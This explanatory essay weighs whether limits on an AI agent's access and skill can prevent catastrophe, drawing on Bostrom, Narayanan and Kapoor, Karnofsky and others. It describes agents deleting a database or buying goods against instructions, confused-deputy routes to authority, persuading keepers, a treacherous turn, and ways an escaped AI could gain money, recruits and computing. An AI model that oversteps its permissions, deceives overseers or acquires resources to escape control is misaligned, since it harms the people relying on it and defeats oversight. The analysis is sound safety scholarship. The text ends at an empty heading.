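# Can limits on what an AI agent can do prevent a catastrophe?

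## What it means to limit what an AI agent can do

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to do it. It might search the web, run code, send a message or spend money, then use the result to choose its next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* describes the shared understanding of the term as still evolving. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, uses a workable definition. It counts only systems that can do most of a task with minimal human oversight, which in practice means that they can make changes on a computer and choose their own tools.

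People who worry about the harm such systems could do can try to give the agent good goals, or they can limit what it is able to do so that its goals matter less. Ordinary security relies heavily on limits. For example, a bank locks its vault even if it hires honest tellers. Guidance for AI agents now uses the same idea. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts "least privilege", the rule that a system should get only the permissions its task requires, first among its principles for managing the risks of agents. Researchers disagree about whether such limits could prevent a catastrophe, partly because the phrase "what an AI can do" is ambiguous.

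### Skill, access and resources

A company's finance office might use one model in three ways. As a text-only adviser, the model answers questions from staff, and people decide what to do with the answers. With an email account, it can write to suppliers, customers and banks. With a connection to the payment system, it can move the company's money.

The model's *skill*, meaning what it can do when it has suitable tools and opportunity, is the same in all three settings. Many papers call this "capability". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, use that word for what a system can do under ideal conditions, when its users draw out its full ability and give it enough resources. If the model can write an email that would persuade a customer to pay the wrong account, it can also write that email as a text-only adviser, but it has no way to send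 it.

The settings differ in *access*, meaning the accounts, tools, money, machines and weapons that someone has given the system both the means and the permission to use. An *affordance* is any resource or opportunity in the environment through which the system can affect the world, such as the email account or the payment system. As Stix and colleagues point out, a system cannot use a skill without the affordance that goes with it, and how close it comes to its full skill depends partly on its affordances. Some affordances also let a system gain others. In their example, a system with access to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

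A *permission* is an authorization to use an affordance in a stated way. The office might let the model draft emails but not send them, or pay invoices only up to $500. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference between affordances and permissions with a social media site. A system should be unable to post if it can open and read the site but lacks permission to publish, or if it has permission to publish but can't reach the site.

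A permission can be technically enforced or merely written as an instruction. If the payment software rejects every invoice above $500, the agent can't pay one without breaking the software. If the $500 rule is only a line in the agent's instructions, the agent can still pay larger invoices, and the limit holds only as long as the agent follows instructions, which depends on its goals and reliability.

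An agent's *resources* are everything it can draw on, whether somebody gave it or the agent acquired it. Suppose the model with the email account finds the password to the payment system in an old message, or persuades a clerk to pay an invoice. Nobody gave it the company's money, but the money is now among its resources. Even the text-only adviser has acquired some resources if the staff habitually do whatever it suggests. Much of the argument over limiting AI agents concerns how far an agent's resources can exceed the access it was given.

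### Capability control and motivation selection

The usual way of classifying the remedies comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with machines that far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom starts from what economists call a principal-agent problem. John Danaher, who summarized the relevant chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses. The buyer cannot check how many houses that person really viewed, and knows that the person cares more about the fee than about the house. Bostrom's "control problem" is the version in which the developers are the principal and the agent is a machine, possibly one much cleverer than they are.

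He sorts the solutions into two classes. *Capability control* restricts what the AI can do, so that it poses no great threat whatever its motives. *Motivation selection* shapes what it wants, so that it would not do great harm even if it could. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, describes four options for motivation selection. Developers could write rules into the system directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They could also build a system that aims only to do small tasks in a narrow setting, give it a procedure for working out the right values, or start from a mind that already has decent motives and make it smarter. Motivation selection roughly matches what researchers now call *alignment*. A *misaligned* system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended.

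Capability control also comes in four kinds, and Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reprint Bostrom's short definitions of them.

- *Boxing* confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its keepers have approved. The box can be physical, such as a sealed room that blocks radio waves, or informational, such as a terminal on which the system may answer only yes or no.
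- *Incentive methods* put the system in an environment where cooperation pays. In one version the keepers pay it in cryptographic tokens, strings of numbers that it values above everything else, and destroy the tokens if it ever tries to seize them.
- *Stunting* makes the system less able, for instance by running it on slow hardware or cutting its memory. A variant starves it of data, so that it can work on peptide chemistry, say, and nothing else.
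- *Tripwires* are tests and detectors, possibly hidden from the system, that shut it down when they register something dangerous. They can watch for an attempt to leave the box, for a jump in ability, or for suspicious changes in the system's internal processing.

Stunting, boxing, incentives and tripwires share a label, but only the first two restrict a model's skill or access. Stunting limits its skill, while boxing takes away channels to the outside world and leaves its skill unchanged. The distinction blurs when a box keeps information out, because a system that never reads about a subject may never become good at it.

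Changing an agent's incentives is the clearest example of a control that doesn't limit what the agent can do. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates controlling a system's options, meaning what it could do if it tried, from controlling its incentives, meaning which of those options make sense given its objectives. A system may refrain from impersonating a human because it expects to be caught and penalized, even though it is still able to do so.

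Bostrom's token scheme shows how much incentive methods can depend on the system's motives. The next token is worth 99 percent of all the utility still open to the system, and the token after that is worth 99 percent of the remainder. Defecting carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, while cooperating carries a risk below 1 percent. By defecting for the sake of the distant future, the system could therefore gain at most the last 1 percent, most of which cooperation would bring anyway, and it would add more than a percentage point to the risk of losing the other 99 percent. So the system cooperates, provided that it values tokens in exactly this way and believes those odds. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, note that many arguments from incentives "lean on assumptions about AI motivations", which are hard to justify. Capability control was supposed to work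 without such assumptions. Danaher, too, found Bostrom's classification confusing here, because incentive methods seem to overlap with motivation selection.

A tripwire is better described as an alarm that triggers a limit. The system keeps all its skill and access until the tripwire fires and the shutdown removes both, so the tripwire protects people only if it fires before the harm is done. For the rest of the argument, *capability limits* are restrictions on skill, access or both, which include stunting and boxing. The modern rule of least privilege is a loose form of boxing in which people deliberately leave the agent some access, because an agent with none would be of little use.

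The standard view is that capability control can supplement alignment but cannot replace it. *Superintelligence 20*, part of a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes his view that capability control is a short-term measure and that developers will at some point want to select the motivations of their AIs. His main reason is that a clever enough system might find a way around the restrictions. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer may meanwhile release a system with no restrictions.

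According to the same notes, the verdict may be too pessimistic, since a system under control might be almost as useful as one that shares its keepers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. The notes also cite some critics. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, thought that Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting off an AI's power, at the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions people disliked. Robin Hanson argued that people trust their neighbors because of shared institutions rather than shared values, and that bringing AIs into those institutions matters more than getting their values right. Clegg and Kelly both assume that somebody can still reach the switch or the code, which Bostrom doubted, so their replies do little to settle the disagreement. Ten years after the book, *AI Safety Landscape for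 Large Language Models* (2024) still described it as unknown whether the control problem can be solved, with scholars on both sides and no formal proof that safe control is possible.

Capability limits have an advantage over alignment because they do not depend on why a system would do harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control requires a system that has the necessary skill and either a propensity to use it against human intentions or a person who designs or instructs the system to undermine control. A model that faithfully serves its user does not prevent harm when the user intends it. An agent without a login to the payment system cannot steal money through it, whether the harmful aim comes from the model or the user, unless the agent can get the login some other way.

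### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether limits can prevent a catastrophe also depends on what counts as one. To clarify this, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then sorted outcomes into three degrees, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

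*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion, a threshold for national-level events from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Two real incidents serve as examples. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases the agent had the affordance to act but not the permission, and only an instruction or a trained habit was there to stop it.

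*Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps with heavy losses. In CyberChain Reaction, a scenario Stix and colleagues take from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports operate very slowly. People eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. In another example, an AI system escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are in this category.

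*Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. Its example is human extinction, and the remaining four scenarios all end there.

A *catastrophe*, then, is harm on a national or global scale that is very costly or impossible to reverse. This includes the Bounded and Strict degrees but not Deviation. The estimated costs of the 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both, so it shows only one measurement. That is precise enough to distinguish a deleted database from a war, but not to rank one war against another. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its cost was too uncertain to estimate. When they wrote in 2025, they knew of no real event that had crossed even the lower threshold, so every example above it is hypothetical.

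### Three views of the danger

Researchers who accept these distinctions can still disagree about which limits matter. On one view, an agent can do no more harm than the tools, money, machines and weapons it controls allow, however clever it is, so whether it can cause a catastrophe depends on what it controls. On another, a capable agent will gain resources beyond those it was given at the start, by breaking into systems or persuading people to hand them over, so its initial access is a poor guide to what it can eventually do. On a third, access to destructive assets is dangerous whatever the agent is like, because even a system with the right goals can malfunction. Stix and colleagues accordingly reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

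## The case that an agent is bounded by the resources it controls

The view that an agent can do no more harm than the things it controls allow rests on a short argument.

1. An agent can bring about only what its resources allow.
2. Most agents' resources fall far short of what a catastrophe would take.
3. People decide what to give an agent.
4. So control over resources is the binding constraint on whether an agent can cause a catastrophe.

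A model that answers questions about train times might have only a chat window and a copy of the timetable. If it goes wrong, some travelers miss their trains, and it is hard to see how a cleverer model with the same access could do much worse. Access is also easier to check than goals. A railway company may not know its model's goals, but it can list the accounts it opened for the model and close them.

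However, the argument's first premise is about resources, including any the agent acquires for itself, while the premise about people's decisions is only about access. This difference matters if agents get resources beyond their access, because people then decide only what an agent starts with. A defense of the conclusion therefore has to show that the gap between access and resources stays small. The word "most" also limits the argument. One agent is enough to cause a catastrophe, so even if the typical agent is poorly equipped, people still have to find and guard the exceptions.

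### When a constraint binds

A constraint *binds* if loosening it would change the outcome. A bakery with oven space for ten loaves but only enough flour for two can bake two loaves. Flour is the binding constraint because the bakery could bake more bread with more flour, but not with another oven.

The same reasoning applies to an agent, and some invented numbers illustrate it. Suppose the worst harm an agent could do equals its skill or its resources, whichever is smaller. An agent with skill 10 and resources 2 can do 2 units of harm. Suppose instead that harm equals the square root of skill times resources, so that more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other.

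| Rule for harm | Skill 10, resources 2 | Skill doubled to 20 | Resources doubled to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(skill, resources) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| √(skill × resources) | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Under the first rule, doubling resources doubles the harm, but doubling skill has no effect. Under the second, doubling either one increases the harm by 41 percent, so both skill and resources limit the harm.

The choice of rule matters most for the worst harm the agent could cause. Suppose a catastrophe begins at 8 units of harm. An agent with resources of 2 can never cause one under the first rule, however skilled it becomes, but under the second it can once its skill reaches 32. Halving its resources still cuts the harm by 29 percent under the second rule, but no fixed limit on resources caps the harm, so people would have to keep tightening access as the agent's skill grew. The argument for resource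 limits therefore depends on something close to the first rule being true, at least for the kinds of harm that matter.

### Four buttons and two bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that makes the opening premise precise. They called it *empowerment*. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. In symbols,

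$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S),$$

where $A$ is the action, $S$ is the later state, and $I(A;S)$ is the number of bits that the state reveals about the action. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions.

An agent with four buttons, each of which puts a room into a different state, has an empowerment of 2 bits. If it presses them equally often, anyone who looks at the room afterwards learns which button it pressed, and identifying one of four takes two yes-or-no answers. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits, and an agent whose actions do nothing has zero. If two of the four buttons did the same thing, the agent could reach only three states and would have about 1.6 bits.

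This calculation doesn't include the agent's intelligence. Empowerment measures what an agent could do with the panel, so a genius and a coin-tosser at the same panel both have 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* therefore treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment. The premise needs a limit on influence that holds however clever the agent is, and empowerment provides one.

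Skill matters again when the agent can act more than once. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives T times the logarithm of the number of actions as an upper bound for T steps. Three presses on the panel therefore allow at most 6 bits, or 64 different histories. If only one of the 64 opens the safe, a clever agent may work out which one it is, while a dull agent presses at random. The bound is the same for both, but the clever agent is far more likely to open the safe.

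Empowerment is also a poor measure of danger because it counts how many outcomes an agent can choose among, not how bad they are. A panel that can turn a lamp red, green, blue or white scores 2 bits, while a switch that either launches a missile or leaves it in its silo scores 1. The original definition also leaves out effects that the agent cannot sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor that registers where the box is. Such effects still matter for safety, because a box that falls on someone hurts them whether or not the robot can sense it. Versions of the measure that directly track the state of the world avoid this problem.

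The ceiling also becomes very loose for an agent that can write. A 100-character message using 26 letters and a space has 27¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 475 bits. How many of those messages would lead to different outcomes depends on who reads them and what the readers do next, and nobody can list everything a message might get people to do. The mathematics is also harder. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

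### What an agent can cause through others

Mark Miller, a computer scientist who works on secure programming, distinguishes what a program has permission to do directly from its *authority*. Authority covers everything the program can cause, including what other programs or people do when they act on its messages.

Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988 and named it the *confused deputy*. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write to a billing file. Its users did not, but they could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Through the compiler, the user had the authority to destroy a file they had no permission to change, and doing so took neither a break-in nor much intelligence.

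An AI agent can be in the same position as that user. Suppose a company has a model that sends email and a second program that pays any correctly formatted invoice below $500 that arrives by email. The model can spend $499 as often as the second program will accept an invoice from it, but an auditor who reads only the model's permissions will conclude that it cannot spend money.

Whether an agent can bring about only what its resources allow, as the opening premise says, depends on what counts as a resource. If resources include every program and person that will act on the agent's output, the premise is true, but nearly by definition. If they include only what the agent has access to, Hardy's compiler is a counterexample. The first reading also makes it harder to defend the premise that people decide what an agent gets, because they would have to know what everyone downstream of the agent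 will do with its messages. They could list those uses for the train-times model, but not for a model that advises thousands of officials.

Engineers can close particular gaps. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the compiler would use the user's rights for that job instead of its own. A company could likewise make its payment program check who approved each invoice. This is harder with a human clerk, because the company wants the clerk to use discretion.

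### Limits that lie outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of the case in 2025, in an essay and a newsletter both titled AI as Normal Technology. They think the effects of a technology depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", so they consider intelligence the wrong quantity to ask about when comparing AI with humans. In their view, people have become more powerful by mastering tools, and biology contributed little.

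If people's power comes from outside their brains, an AI's power can also come from outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. Risks arise when somebody deploys a system, so individuals, companies and governments can intervene at many points. An AI cannot redesign itself to remove the many limits on its power that lie outside it. This is their answer to *recursive self-improvement*, the idea that an AI could make itself smarter and then use the gain to improve itself further. A medical model that doubled its skill overnight would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients.

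Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect that people will hand over access slowly. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and the two attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety concerns. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Regulators slow adoption further in areas such as medical devices.

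For the systems that people do deploy, Narayanan and Kapoor favor audits, monitoring and least privilege. They are wary of relying on a model's good values to prevent misuse, because the model would need a great deal of personal information to judge a user's intent, and giving it that information would violate least privilege. For instance, they would rather counter phishing with email filters, browser warnings and trained staff than with a model that refuses to write suspicious emails. They conclude that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

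Scott Alexander's first objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is to the claim about slow access. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, published the reply. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, but the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may have few good AI tools for sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having any say.

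That figure counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though perhaps not in the way Alexander intends. A doctor who pastes a treatment plan into a chatbot gives it no access to the ward, but does give it some authority in Miller's sense, because a patient may get a different drug as a result. People can be quick to act on what an AI tells them even when they are slow to connect it to machinery, and an inventory of its access would not show that influence.

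Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI remains near the human level, but his larger objection is that it probably wouldn't work much beyond that. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password protects people against ordinary criminals, but if Mossad wants their data, it will replace their phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. Alexander thinks an adversarial superintelligence would be in the Mossad category, and that the sensible plan is to avoid making it an enemy.

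The joke barely weakens the resource argument, because Mossad has drones, uranium and a state behind it. It shows that a skilled adversary with enormous resources is frightening, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. Alexander's related point about spies is better. Intelligence agencies have excellent locks but still worry about whether their employees are loyal, because insiders already have access to what the locks protect. An AI agent that does useful work inside a company is also an insider with this kind of access.

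In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander mostly talks past them. He treats recursive self-improvement as the crux, while they think it would leave the external bottlenecks in place. But many of those bottlenecks are people, such as regulators, managers and customers. Alexander expects AI companies to use superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, and pointing out that an AI cannot remove red tape by improving its own design does not answer him.

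Narayanan and Kapoor also reply with a forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much depends on this forecast. Even if it is correct, it does not cover an official who lets an AI skip a slow review to clear a backlog, since he may be acting entirely in his own interest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on an online forum, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between machines and people. They deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people assisted by AI. According to the reply, this is true by construction, since every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the assisted human. The problem shows in chess, where a human and a computer together could for years beat the strongest computer alone, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing.

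Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example, which they attribute to speed, but think few real-world tasks resemble chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also asks where technology came from, if not from intelligence. That is a fair objection to the view that human power comes entirely from tools, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that an inventor without materials, money or colleagues changes very little.

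### Authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar position by thinking about political leaders. In a May 2026 post, he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Somebody pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition makes intelligence the same thing as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it, since, as Patel notes, physicists don't run the world.

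He suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people here, because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. In real life, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to make large numbers of people cooperate. Trump is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with the success of nations. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

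Patel's account supports the premise that people decide what resources an agent gets. People grant this kind of authority and can take it back. A president who loses an election is just as intelligent after leaving office but no longer commands an army. If an AI's power had to come from the same source, people could refuse to grant it.

However, Patel does not conclude that AI is safe. He accepts that a machine could have whatever drives and skills Trump has, and claims only that training on tasks like coding is not strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. Such firms would gain customers, credit and property lawfully, with people's consent at every step. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's resources stay at the level people first set.

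Readers raised several good objections in the comments on Dwarkesh Podcast. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Other traits matter too, such as charisma and the desire for power, but this doesn't show that intelligence matters little. Another reader doubted that comparisons among humans reveal much about the gap between AI and humans, which might be more like the one between humans and lions. This is a weakness in Patel's evidence. Height may be a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but that doesn't mean height is unimportant in basketball.

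Other readers questioned whether an AI needs outside collaborators. A single human needs other people for any large project, whereas an AI can copy itself and share memories between the copies. That weakens the comparison with Trevithick, who could not copy himself. But the copies would still have to run on computers that somebody owns, so copying changes what an AI needs from people without removing the need.

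An AI might also be unusually good at winning trust, because it could talk to every voter individually. One reply is that an agent's reach grows faster than its accountability, since companies have spent heavily on securing AI agents but there are still few ways to prove that a particular person approved a particular action. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because if nobody can tell who approved a payment or an order, an agent can have a great deal of authority that nobody meant to give it.

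In reply to the line about physicists, *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that powerful people can't raise their own intelligence much, so they hire intelligent people, including physicists. This fits a rule in which both skill and resources matter, and it suggests that anyone who already has resources will want to add skill.

### Intelligence without matching power

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised many of these doubts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), more than a decade before Patel. Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in the paper, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015, and objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

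Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over nature. Davis answered that the animals that preceded humans had undergone a much larger increase without gaining any such power. Bostrom expected the relation of a superintelligence to humans to be like that of a human to a mouse. "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Davis asked. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

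Davis was equally unimpressed by speed. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one does, but it takes ten times as long. He also thought Bostrom had made superintelligence nearly omnipotent, since in Bostrom's account it would easily outwit eight billion people who objected to being enslaved or exterminated.

Rob Bensinger replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He says that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent and that his argument doesn't need it to be. Humans are far from all-powerful and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

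Bensinger thinks the time an AI could save is the reason to worry. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human scientist could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. He compares this to sending a person a thousand years into the past with whatever modern knowledge and technology they wanted. Such a traveler could plausibly become dominant.

The reply to Davis on speed is convincing, because in any contest, being able to do something eventually is no use if the other side has already done it. The time traveler example is less convincing, because Bensinger lets him bring technology with him. A traveler with a crate of modern medicines and machine guns has resources as well as knowledge, so we can't tell from the story which of the two gives him his advantage. If he brought only his knowledge, he would first have to rely on other people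 for food.

Bensinger concedes in a footnote that if a scientific breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it may limit an AI more than its thinking speed does. Humans would then find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress. Even an AI that had finished all the theory would have to wait for the accelerator to be funded and built, and thinking faster would not shorten the wait. Bensinger thinks such obstacles may exist but that nobody should gamble on them.

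Davis and Bensinger disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post from the same period, suggests dividing it into resources, such as hardware, money, knowledge and physical manipulators, and abilities, such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation. We can then ask which abilities would gain an AI which resources. This is the right question for the resource argument, and comparing brains or speeds doesn't answer it.

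Hardware is a resource, but a model that runs on more of it may also become more skilled. An agent that gains control of a data center could therefore increase its resources and its skill at once, an effect the simple formulas leave out.

### When the assets are already large

Davis thought people would have to act deliberately to keep an AI's resources low. He wanted programs with great physical power, such as those that control the power grid or nuclear bombs, to be conventional programs whose behavior people understand very well. He thought these programs would also need protection from sabotage by AIs, though no more than they already need against humans. As a further precaution, he wanted every machine to have an off switch, and any machine that might try to preserve itself to have one it cannot reach or block.

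These instructions are for keeping the premise about poor resources true, and the argument is no reassurance once somebody ignores them. An agent that runs a country's air defenses can still bring about only what its resources allow, but those resources now allow a catastrophe. In the illustration where harm is the smaller of skill and resources, raising the resources of the agent with skill 10 from 2 to 1,000 raises the ceiling of harm from 2 to 10, past the level of 8 where a catastrophe began. Skill is now the binding constraint, so any gain in skill raises the harm directly. People who had relied on limited access would then be relying on the agent's incompetence or its good intentions.

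Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* summarizes the writer Jessica Dai's argument that fear of advanced AI presupposes a world in which people choose to outsource their decisions and give AIs direct access to things like the power grid. Dai is right that this would be a choice, but governments and companies may well make it. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts show that a military with very large assets wants to use these systems, though not that any model controls a weapon.

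Patel's observation about presidents also applies to AI systems. If power comes mainly from holding a position that others obey, an AI system in such a position would be powerful even if it were no cleverer than the person it replaced.

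## The case that a capable agent will not stay within what it was given

A company that starts an agent with one email account and a small budget has not necessarily decided what the agent will control a year later. People who distrust limits on access think a capable enough agent could use its skill to acquire more resources, and would have a reason to do so whatever its goal.

### Why Bostrom expected limits to fail or only delay

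Bostrom's doubts about capability control start from the skills he expected a superintelligence to have. Holden Karnofsky lists them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) as AI research, breaking into computers, manipulating people, making money, planning and inventing weapons. An agent could use several of these to gain resources directly, getting computers by hacking, people's help by manipulation, and money through business. If it was good enough at all three, it could start with almost nothing, and the access it was given would soon be a poor guide to the resources it had.

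Boxing is meant to prevent this by closing the channels through which a system could use these skills. But a box that lets nothing out is useless, so its keepers leave at least one channel open and read what comes through it. Bostrom saw the reader as a weak point because a system far better than people at persuasion might talk a keeper into giving it more access. Restricting the system to yes-or-no answers makes this harder, but it also removes most of the information the system could have given them.

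It is hard to decide how far to stunt a system. One that is too limited does no useful work, but one that is slightly too able may improve itself until its keepers can no longer control it. Tests might not find the safe range, because a system that expects its keepers to release it for good behavior has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to disobey them. Bostrom called this switch a *treacherous turn*.

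These arguments are strongest when applied to a system far beyond human ability. If the system is only about as persuasive as a good salesperson, a rule that three people must agree before anyone opens the box is a serious obstacle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the most pessimistic position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose. They also think it would defeat humanity by some route that people could not predict, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it. This prediction is hard to assess because no list of restrictions on an agent can refute it, and the argument includes no estimate of how much skill an agent would need to get past a particular restriction.

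### Many copies instead of one superintelligence

Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a human working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its developer could run. Using figures adapted from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

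That many copies would outnumber the personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a planet even though its inhabitants could not touch anything on Earth.

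The estimate depends on how much computing power it takes to train a model compared with running it, and that ratio could be wrong by a large factor. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, the developer could still run about 30 million, which is more than the workforce of any company. A bigger problem, again, is that somebody else owns the computers and could shut the copies down. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some way to get computers of its own.

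He also assumes from the outset that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other to do it. He uses this assumption to dismiss the objection that AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would keep one another in check, because if they all side against humans, only their total matters. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, but AIs with different goals might compete with each other as readily as with people, and some might report the others.

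Governments might respond by allowing only a few such systems to run. Karnofsky thinks this could be more dangerous, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The world would be full of computers that could run AIs but weren't, and a single AI that got loose would have little competition for them. Limiting the number of AIs therefore helps much less unless someone also guards the computers.

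### From a small foothold to large resources

Karnofsky's scenarios involve growth through income, people, computing and dependence. Each has its own requirements, and people could interrupt each at a different place.

To earn an income, an agent needs paid work and a way to keep the money. Many models can already do the work, but keeping the money is harder because a model's earnings normally belong to the company that runs it. Banks can insist on knowing who controls an account, and a company can compare what its agents earn with the income it records. These checks fail if an accomplice holds the money, so they depend partly on the next step.

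An agent that recruits people can use them to do physical tasks and to act where a legal identity is required. According to Karnofsky, an AI might recruit people through deception or threats, or through sincere promises to treat its allies well once it is in charge. Any recruit might go to the police, however. An organization can protect itself by requiring a second person to approve important actions and by confirming unusual requests through a separate channel. People who don't know they are working for an AI are harder to guard against, because they see nothing to report.

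An agent with more computing could run more copies of itself, or a larger and more skilled model. Computing requires chips and a great deal of electricity, so large-scale growth is hard to hide. Data center owners can ask their customers what they are running and can cut off the power. Karnofsky worries that AIs could use a company's machines for their own ends while appearing to do their assigned jobs. To catch this, the company would have to check what its computers are doing, not only whether the results look good.

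Institutions can also come to depend on an agent simply because it does good work for a long time. Suppose a tax office lets an agent handle appeals, and after some years no one on the staff remembers how to handle them. The office can still switch the agent off, but it would have to abandon the appeals, so the agent is somewhat protected from shutdown even though it never sought protection. The office could prevent this by keeping trained staff and practicing without the agent, but that costs money every year and has no visible benefit, so it is an obvious target for budget cuts.

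Dependence is probably the hardest of the four to stop, because nobody has to break a rule. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. This resembles Patel's picture of automated firms that grow through ordinary business, and it requires much less skill from the agent than an escape does.

An agent that has escaped its limits still relies on people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. Until machines can do all that work, destroying human society would also destroy the agent's supplies. This dependence gives people time, but it doesn't stop the agent from gaining influence in the meantime.

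### When the first limit stops binding

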